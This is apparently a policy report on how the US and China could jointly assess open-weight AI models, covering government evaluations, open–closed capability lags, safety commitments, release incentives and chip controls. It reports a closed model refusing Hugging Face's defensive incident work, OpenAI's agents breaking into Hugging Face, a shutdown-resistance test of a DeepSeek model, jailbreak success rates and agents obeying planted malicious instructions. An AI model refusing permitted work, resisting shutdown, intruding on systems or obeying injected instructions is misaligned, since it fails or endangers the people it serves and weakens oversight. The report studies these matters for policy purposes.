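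CAISI's evaluations identify the American model that a Chinese one resembles, but mostly do not take this step. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about equal in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier, in February 2026. Chinese and American officials could accept every number in the report and still disagree about the risk. A Chinese official could argue that the release was harmless because Anthropic had been selling access to such a model for months. An American official could answer that Anthropic kept control of its model and Z.AI did not.

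The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 comes closest to a plain statement of danger. The model completed the entire attack on the simulated company network in one of ten attempts, a result statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. On ExploitBench, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the strongest closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 weaknesses.

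This assessment was unusual because it came out before the model's weights did. Moonshot had put K3 online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes released their findings on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have delayed the weights, although the institutes did not ask it to. Testing this early limited them to a small selection of tests because of how K3 was hosted.

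The main attraction of open weights is that others can repeat a test, but they normally cannot do so until the model is released, which is too late for their results to inform the release. A developer could avoid this by giving testers the weights in confidence some weeks earlier. The testers could publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and outsiders could later confirm that the model they downloaded was the one tested. OpenAI's worst-case study fell slightly short of this standard because the researchers used a near-final version of gpt-oss, which they considered similar in ability to the released model.

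### Two institutes and one threshold

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute test the same model, each with 100 tasks of the same kind. They have agreed that a model must score below 35% to be released. The American institute measures 42% and the Chinese institute 30%, so only the American institute wants to stop the release.

The standard error of a score *p* on *n* independent tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the difference between the two scores, it is

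√(0.42 × 0.58/100 + 0.30 × 0.70/100) = 0.067,

or 6.7 percentage points. The gap of 12 points is therefore about 1.8 standard errors. If the two institutes were measuring exactly the same thing, chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in 13 comparisons. That is too often to accuse anyone of cheating.

The obvious remedy is to use more tasks. With 400 each and the same scores, every standard error halves.

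| | 100 tasks each | 400 tasks each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American score (42%) | 1.4 standard errors above the threshold | 2.8 above |
| Chinese score (30%) | 1.1 below | 2.2 below |
| Gap between the scores | 1.8 standard errors | 3.6 |

With 400 tasks, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 comparisons. But the institutes are no closer to agreement. Each now has good statistical grounds for its own verdict, whereas with 100 tasks each had to admit that the true figure might lie on the other side of the threshold.

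The American and Chinese scores must differ for some reason other than luck. Perhaps the American team allowed the model ten times as many tokens or wrote better instructions. Adding more tasks can't remove such a difference, but the teams can find it by exchanging set-ups, which is easy with open weights because both can run the model themselves. If the Chinese team uses the American instructions and token limit and also gets 42%, the teams don't disagree about the model or the tasks. They only have to settle how much effort, in tokens and instructions, the agreement should assume.

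Averaging the scores at that point would be a mistake, because the average of 36%, barely above the threshold, represents an attacker who tries moderately hard, and nobody has proposed that as the threat. If the parties agreed at the start to plan for a determined attacker, they should use the 42% score.

### The argument over CAISI's comparisons

CAISI has published more evaluations of Chinese open-weight models than any other government body mentioned here, so its record gives some idea of what Beijing would be asked to accept. Its first evaluation, in September 2025, did little to encourage acceptance. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to CAISI's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese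 AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) used the word "adversary" near the top.

When testers used a common trick to get around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they were reading. These findings deserved a better introduction, because the weaknesses are real and Chinese users have as much reason to worry about them as Americans do.

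However, CAISI listed them alongside findings about price, popularity and politics. It counted how often the models repeated misleading claims made by the Chinese Communist Party, and did the same for Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. China's rules require services offered to the public to control political content, so Beijing will not treat this agreement as a safety defect. Washington may have good reasons to measure it, but should publish the political results separately if it wants Chinese officials to read the other findings.

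Lutnick also said that DeepSeek's technical weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This confuses the risk to a model's users with the risk to everyone else. A weak model may be a bad choice for the company that uses it, but it is usually less dangerous to others because it gives attackers less help. A shared assessment concerns the risk to others, where higher capability scores indicate greater danger.

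The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro is more technical. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, about eight months old. CAISI says it committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, and that the set includes two tests whose questions are not public. That is a good defence of the eight-month figure against the suspicion that CAISI picked tests that suited it, but a weaker defence of the chart in which CAISI contrasts DeepSeek's choice of tests with its own, because CAISI's side of the chart contains only tests on which DeepSeek does worse.

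CAISI also acknowledges that its scores on one public programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions and token limits. The limits apply to American models too, but they may lower some models' scores more than others'.

A similar objection applies to the comparison of safeguards in the GLM-5.2 report. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters and the Chinese models without added filters. This reflects what happens when people run an open-weight model themselves, and CAISI says results from Z.AI's own service might differ. The test fairly compares two ways of releasing a model, but it is a poor guide to which company trains its models more carefully.

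The 2026 reports are much drier than the first one, and they acknowledge the models' strengths. A Chinese engineer could use CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, which described it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found it more resistant to hijacking than other open models.

Chinese evaluations do not yet directly check CAISI's results. The Beijing group Fangcun tested whether DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash would resist being shut down, while CAISI tested a different model, V4 Pro, on hacking, programming and science. It would be far more informative if a Chinese group repeated CAISI's ExploitBench run on GLM-5.2, since the test and the weights are both public.

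### How far open models lag behind

Most assessments find that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, but they measure the delay in different ways. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the then-leading model was not significantly better. The delay averaged four months.

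The estimated delay depends heavily on how "not significantly better" is defined. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of its data to allow for uncertainty, and it counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of those calculations. If the open model's best estimate must be higher than the closed model's, the delay grows to six months. Epoch adds that it may be understating the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers sometimes don't release their best models.

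UK AISI looked only at cyber security. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, but the institute trusts this result less because it has fewer networks than tasks. The institute had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

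Epoch's cyber index provides more recent figures. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly on building attacks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. In October 2026, the index put GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. This number is higher than UK AISI's, but the two indexes use different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a third index and found the shortest delay of all.

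| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber security | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber security | 6 to 7 months |

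The estimates conflict less than they seem to. CAISI and UK AISI tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability on different tasks, and both found it level with Opus 4.6, although it placed lower on UK AISI's simulated networks. This may be the best evidence so far that two governments can reach the same finding about an open-weight model, but the US and UK are close allies and also test models together.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how much the leaders have improved in the meantime. In June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on yaroslavvb's chosen index, the same as a closed model 3.4 months older. By then the best closed model had reached 60.

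### Whether the lag gives a warning

UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. When a closed model shows a new ability to break into computers, defenders can use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before an open model with the same ability appears. Attackers can then use the open model without being monitored. An international assessment could give this period a formal purpose. If it reported a serious finding about a closed model, every government would know what open models might be able to do once the lag has passed, and developers could decide in advance how to handle them.

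Uren (2026) is more pessimistic in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He reads a June warning from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as a sign that they no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. He may be right in the long run, but a delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use the time.

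It is unclear when open models will match the hacking ability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen. Counting the institute's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months from April 2026 gives a date between August and November, but the institute says its estimate does not predict when open models will match these two. Kimi K3's results in July suggested that it would take longer, since the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with Mythos Preview's 57.2%. The next open model could still close that gap in one step. If closed developers keep their best models private, there may be no public warning.

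Price is another concern, because an attacker with a cheaper model can afford more attempts. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one full run on its simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model doesn't get as far into the network, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated. He says a hospital, unlike a gang of extortionists, cannot change its methods in a week.

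An experiment in October 2026 supports Papadatos. The developers of the Firefox browser publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, which can show attackers where the weakness is while most users are still exposed. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. If defenders use their months of warning to find and fix hundreds of weaknesses, they will also reveal those weaknesses to attackers, and organisations that take weeks to install an update will be in danger from each one.

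## What have open-weight developers promised, and what do their businesses reward?

Several of the main open-weight developers promised in writing in May 2024 to hold back any model that is too dangerous. Meta, Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two Emirati organisations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), were among the sixteen companies and institutes that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. OpenAI and Google also signed.

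### The Seoul commitments

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, each signatory promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised to check how close its models came to those thresholds and to explain in advance what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the companies agreed, they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all".

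However, each company sets its own thresholds, so two signatories could keep the promise and still make opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. The text also leaves each company to explain what part outsiders play, if any, in checking its work. Signatories may change their approach later if they say so publicly and give reasons.

The commitments mention weights only as something a company should protect from theft before release, and don't discuss publishing them. But the companies promised to consider "foreseeable use and misuse" and how well their safeguards would work in the setting where people use the model. It is foreseeable that someone will strip the refusals from a downloaded model, so on a strict reading the promise requires open-weight developers to run the misuse fine-tuning tests that OpenAI and Z.AI now favour.

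Under another clause, which could matter more to governments, companies' thresholds should align with any relevant international agreements their home governments have joined. If the US, China and the UAE agreed on a threshold for open-weight models, Meta, Z.AI, G42 and TII would already have promised to respect it, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba would not, because they didn't sign in Seoul.

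### Who published a framework

The signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. That month the British government added more names to the list of signatories, according to its page of the same title (2024). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks who has published a framework. The middle column below shows each developer's status on METR's list in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

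| Developer | Framework by December 2025 | Later evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Yes | Outside reviewers said in July 2026 that it had weakened its pledge to pause |
| G42 | Yes | Unconfirmed whether it has ever held a model back |
| Mistral | No | Received a failing safety grade in July 2026 |
| TII | No | Unconfirmed |
| Z.AI | No | Co-wrote a framework with Concordia AI and delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, both in 2026 |
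| MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined later | No | Unconfirmed |

METR listed six signatories without any safety framework, and all but the American company Inflection AI publish weights. Most are fairly small, so they may have lacked staff more than willingness. G42 had outside help with its framework. Siméon Campos says in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that his organisation, SaferAI, co-wrote it.

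A published framework can also be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against established risk management practice, and the median score was about 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%.

Some companies have since retreated from their own rules. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of reviewers to grade companies on safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the panel said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near certain thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The Seoul text allows such changes as long as the company explains them.

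Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI all failed the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and Mistral came last. But Mistral has signed the European Code of Practice, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories of its safety chapter must base release decisions on whether the systemic risks are acceptable. Mistral's European promise probably matters more than its Seoul promise, because the EU can now enforce the law behind the Code.

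### Promises and practice in China

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a separate set of AI safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to test their models for weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and study the risks of advanced systems. These commitments are useful, but they are easier to keep than the Seoul ones because they don't require a company to set thresholds or withhold a model that crosses them.

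How well the signatories have kept these promises is unconfirmed. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight developers and listed a safety framework for each of the five American companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba Cloud.

Chinese developers' release practices changed in 2026. Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it, and DeepSeek adopted its release policy on 3 December. That policy is only days old and has not yet stopped a release. It is unconfirmed what tests Alibaba's open Qwen models must pass before publication.

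Z.AI is the best case to examine. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August the company warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that, to the knowledge of Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. Wagner is not an independent source, because Concordia works with Z.AI.

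The test results explain the caution. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Z.AI's own figures for ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on browser software. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%, although Z.AI had changed only the fine-tuning. The company had trained the model to find flaws but had not intended such a large gain in its ability to exploit them. A compute threshold like Europe's could easily miss a gain that comes from fine-tuning alone.

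Two details weaken the example. Z.AI announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing, so the two weeks look more like time to prepare than time to decide whether to publish. And while it was still holding back the flagship's weights, the company released those of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters. It is unconfirmed whether Flash went through the same security tests.

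### The open letter of July 2026

That same summer, American companies argued publicly about whether open weights were dangerous at all. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, and Washington was reportedly considering curbs on Chinese models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). On 24 July Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted an open letter against restrictions (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026).

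Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face were among the first 25 signatories of the open-weights letter. None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed over the following weekend. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Mistral and Amazon. The letter is about American leadership, so it is unsurprising that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI and Alibaba are not on the list.

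Much of the letter makes an economic case. The signatories argue that open weights let small companies and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, that competition between suppliers lowers costs, and that customers can keep control of their data. On security, they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent researchers will find weaknesses sooner than one company can. They also point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

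The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They ask the government to provide computing power for researchers, fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and show restraint in making rules. But The State of AI points out that they propose no threshold for release and no required evaluation, and don't say who would pay the outsiders expected to examine the models.

### Amodei's reply

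Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that refused to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*, writing that the company had never advocated a ban and calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not prevent attacks, because would-be attackers are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

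Amodei wants compulsory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. (Alignment risks arise when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.) Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He says testing would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons. But he also calls for tighter limits on chips and action against large-scale distillation, which would make Beijing less likely to cooperate.

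The two camps are closer on testing than the publicity suggested. The letter favours "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". In late July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters he was open to mandatory tests before deployment, though the "right version matters a lot", according to a post quoted by Mowshowitz. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers, with representatives of open-source developers on its board, the Hindustan Times reported. Both their companies signed the letter.

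Their main disagreement is about timing. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests to establish the risk before release. Waiting for evidence of harm can be reasonable with a closed model, but an open-weight model can't be recalled once that evidence appears. Amodei's argument is much stronger on this point.

However, he does not name a pass mark, an examiner or the consequence of failing. If an open-weight model fails and nobody can make it safer, a compulsory test would effectively ban it. The signatories have good reason to ask who would set the pass mark, particularly if the examiner relied on advice from companies that sell closed models.

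A company could also sign the letter without considering every open release safe. On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3 and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills close to those of the leading models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

### Does openness favour defenders?

Supporters of the letter could point to a recent case. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff first asked a closed commercial model to help them respond. Its safeguards blocked them, so they turned to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, according to The Indian Express. The newspaper thinks the closed model was probably Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but that is a guess.

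The refusal was a failure. A model investigating a break-in has to read malicious code and reason about what the attacker will do next, and requests for this work look much like an attacker's. Other security researchers had already complained that the safeguards on Anthropic's models stopped them from doing defensive work. Hugging Face didn't need anyone's permission to use GLM-5.2 for the investigation.

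However, one successful defence doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Nobody has counted the attackers who used the same model, and attackers don't publish their successes. Hugging Face also has more AI expertise than almost any likely victim, and it makes its money from open models. The case shows that defenders need access to a capable model that will cooperate, which a closed developer could also provide. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills. Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2 if registration took an hour, but a week would have been too long in the middle of an attack.

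The letter's opening comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it looks. Openness makes software safer when its users want flaws repaired, but someone who wants a model's help with an attack will keep the version that gives it. The Hindustan Times adds that outsiders can read source code line by line, whereas published weights are still largely a black box.

Amodei gives a counterexample from biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Defenders can sometimes use the model that found a software flaw to help repair it the same day, but people would still have to test a vaccine designed by a model, manufacture it and deliver it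 to billions.

This is a strong objection to any general rule that openness helps defenders, and the signatories, who discuss only cyberattacks, did not address it. But Amodei describes a danger from future models and does not measure current ones. The best public evidence about an open-weight model is still OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss, which was fairly reassuring, but open models have improved a great deal since then.

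An agreement could treat cyber security and biology differently. In cyber security, governments might accept a delay in a model's release that gives defenders a head start. In biology, a delay of a few weeks would achieve almost nothing, so a model that clearly failed would have to stay unpublished.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia also started the Open Secure AI Alliance, which G42 joined in July 2026. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). Although the alliance's name suggests an interest in security, it is unconfirmed what work the members do together or whether they have adopted any common assessment, so the alliance is so far better evidence of shared commercial interests than of shared testing. Members could adopt a common assessment without waiting for governments,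 for instance by all running the same misuse fine-tuning before they publish a model.

### Why companies give models away

Nvidia benefits from open-weight models because every company that runs a downloaded model needs chips, and Nvidia can sell them whether the model came from California or Beijing. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, its data-centre business brought in $89 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also gain, by renting out the computers that run the models.

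Companies that buy AI services want lower prices. Michele Catasta, president of Replit, a software company that signed the letter, said Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" that everyone would welcome, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

Developers give weights away mainly to win users. Programmers who build their tools around a free model may later pay its developer for a hosted version. Z.AI sells coding subscriptions for $18 to $168 a month and also charges by the token. Publishing weights also helps developers recruit, since researchers can point to work that others use and build on.

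Governments also like open models that extend their country's influence abroad. The Hindustan Times described the free licence of GLM-5.2 as a way for China to present itself as a reliable supplier. In Washington, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly met with several laboratories in July to discuss how American open models could catch up with Chinese ones. A developer that expects government support may worry about losing it if an assessment stops a prestigious release.

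### Why the best models may stay closed

Hosting is a difficult business when anyone can host the same model. In an invented example, a developer spends $50 million on training and expects to sell 50 trillion tokens. It must recover $1 of training cost per million tokens, and if running the model costs another $1, it has to charge at least $2. A rival that downloads the weights paid nothing for the training and can make a profit at $1.20. Any developer that depends on hosting faces this kind of disadvantage.

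Some developers, including Moonshot, have tried to protect themselves through licences. Z.AI requires the largest companies to pass a security review before they use GLM-5.3 commercially, and Z.AI sets the review's scope and method, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. This may improve security, but it also gives Z.AI some control over its most powerful potential competitors.

The simplest protection is to keep the best model closed and publish smaller or older ones, as Alibaba now does. Z.AI is also under pressure to earn more. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, valued at $7 billion, and later announced plans to raise more money in Shanghai, according to CAISI. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said in August that the company was still on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing". If investors push more developers towards closed services, the danger from open releases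 will fall for reasons unrelated to safety, and a company can return to open releases whenever it needs users more than revenue.

### What an assessment costs

For a large developer, the time that tests take is likely to matter more than their price. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July, and on 14 August Z.AI announced a model that tied with it on a widely used index. K3 therefore had about four weeks before an open-weight rival matched it, and a two-week assessment would take up half of such a lead.

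Z.AI lost much less than that from its own delay, because it sold access to GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights. For two weeks nobody else could host the model. A short delay can even be profitable, and the accompanying warning advertised the model's skill. The incentives change if the result is bad enough to stop publication altogether, because the developer then loses the users it hoped to attract and has to explain a failure to its investors.

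Developers that publish weights and offer no paid service get no such compensation for even a short delay. They may also lack the staff for serious tests in biology or cybersecurity. A rule that made every developer pay for its own assessment would be easiest for the richest companies to meet, and those companies mostly sell closed models.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer with a commercial interest in the rules it supports. It already tests its models before release, so a compulsory test would add little to its work but could keep a free competing model off the market. Its demands on chips and distillation would slow Chinese companies in particular. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that the company was moving towards a stock market listing that might value it at a trillion dollars. Amodei says that protecting American companies from competition has never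 been his goal, and he opposed a ban that would have done that. His commercial interest is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the pass mark, but it doesn't refute his argument for testing models before release.

OpenAI and Google have mixed interests. They depend on closed models, as Anthropic does, but they also publish open ones and do business with many of the letter's other signatories. They gave up little by signing, because the letter contained no request that anyone publish a flagship model.

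### Two developers and a failed test

A simple game illustrates why a developer may publish a model that has failed a test, even if it would prefer that no developer published one. Developers A and B each have such a model and must decide whether to publish it without knowing what the other will do. In each cell, the first number is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B releases |
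| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 2, 9 |
| **A releases** | 9, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B waits, A gets 9 by releasing and 6 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 4 by releasing and 2 by waiting. A does better by releasing in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore release and get 4 each, although they would have gotten 6 each by waiting. These numbers include only the companies' own gains, not the harm to the public, which would be greatest when at least one model is released.

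Now suppose that any developer that releases a failed model pays a penalty of 4.

| | B holds back | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| **A releases** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each developer now does better by holding back, whatever the other does. It gets 6 instead of 5 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other releases. A penalty below 4 would also work if it exceeded 3, the extra gain from releasing alone. With a penalty of 2.5, a developer whose rival holds back still prefers to release, because it gets 6.5, while a developer whose rival has already released prefers to hold back. The likely result is one public model instead of two, which protects the public very little.

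The penalty must also be likely. A penalty of 4 deters developers only if they think the chance of facing it is above 75%, since 0.75 × 4 = 3. Everyone can see that a company has published weights, but it is much harder to prove that the model failed an agreed test. A developer that tests in private and withholds the results therefore has a fair chance of escaping the penalty.

If only one company faces the penalty, that company loses, its foreign rival gains and the dangerous model still reaches the public. If A must pay 4 for releasing and B pays nothing, B releases. A would then get 0 by releasing and 2 by holding back, so it holds back, and B gets 9. Without any rule, A would have had 4. American developers make roughly this complaint about rules that wouldn't bind Chinese ones, and this example supports it.

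The companies might manage without a penalty if they expect to meet the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each holds back for as long as the other does, and releases every time after the other has broken the pattern. A developer that breaks it gains 3 now (9 instead of 6) and loses 2 in every later round (4 instead of 6). If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, holding back is worthwhile when

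3 ≤ 2*d*/(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ 0.6.

An established company that expects to publish models for years could meet that condition, but a start-up that is running out of money or expects to keep its next model closed anyway probably could not. This kind of restraint is also fragile with ten developers, because any one of them can end it.

The payoffs are the weakest part of the exercise. A company that earns well from its closed service while withholding the weights may get more than 2 from waiting alone. If governments or customers value a safety record, releasing alone may bring less than 9. Brokers of an agreement could therefore try to change the rewards as well as the penalty, for example by paying for tests or by buying hosted services from developers that withhold their weights.

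### Who could impose a penalty across borders?

The European Commission comes closest, because its rules reach foreign developers that offer weights in Europe. It can now order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall could remove an open-weight model from official European download pages but not from the computers of people who already have it. A smaller company faces a fine of at most €15 million, which may not deter it if it hopes a famous release will add hundreds of millions to its market value.

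The United States could use sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in July that the United States had "the ability to sanction" Chinese companies, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI* (2026), but he was talking about the theft of intellectual property, not unsafe releases. If the United States sanctioned a Chinese company because its model failed an American test, the Chinese government would surely regard the sanction as a trade measure.

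American law is surprisingly lenient toward open models. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down a model in a crisis. Mowshowitz puts its maximum fine at around $20 million a day. The bill covers only models that a company hosts and exempts published weights, which a developer can't shut down. If Congress passed it in this form, a company with a dangerous model would have a new reason to publish the weights instead of hosting the model.

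Private companies could also penalize a developer whose model failed an agreed test. Hugging Face could refuse to list the model, and cloud companies could refuse to host it. The developer could still post the file elsewhere, including on Chinese sites, but it would lose many of the users who make a release worthwhile. However, Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, and Nvidia and the cloud companies earn more when more people run open models. Refusing a model would mean turning away business, and each company could suspect that a competitor would take it.

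Each government has far more power over its own developers than over foreign ones. Beijing regulates DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI directly, and Washington can change American law. If each imposed a penalty above 3 on its own developers, the game would reach the better outcome without either government punishing a foreign company. Each would still need to trust the other to penalise a company whose success it had been celebrating.

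## How do chip controls, copying disputes and curbs on Chinese models affect agreement?

The American and Chinese governments are also arguing over who may buy advanced chips, whether Chinese developers have copied American models, and whether American companies should use Chinese ones. These disputes affect what each side would gain from testing a model and what it would suspect the other of doing with the result, even though they aren't about how to run the test.

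### Chip exports

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released a rule to close a gap in its export controls. Suppliers already needed a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to a Chinese company anywhere, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese company could rent the same chips from a data centre in Malaysia and use them over the internet. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

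Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A separate licence requirement covers the UAE but exempts preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

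A rough calculation shows what 750 chips can do. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. Together the chips would then manage

750 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 3 × 10^17 operations a second.

At that rate it would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 operations, the amount of training computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company could not train a leading model quickly this way unless it rented from several unconnected data centres. Running and fine-tuning most published models takes far fewer chips, so the rule is unlikely to deprive a Chinese institute of the hardware it would need for a shared assessment.

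Washington has been more relaxed about some direct sales. Trump and Xi discussed Nvidia's H200 chip in May, and by July H200s were "starting to trickle into China" after a ban, according to The Business Times' *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all*. The number of licences the Commerce Department has granted since then is unconfirmed.

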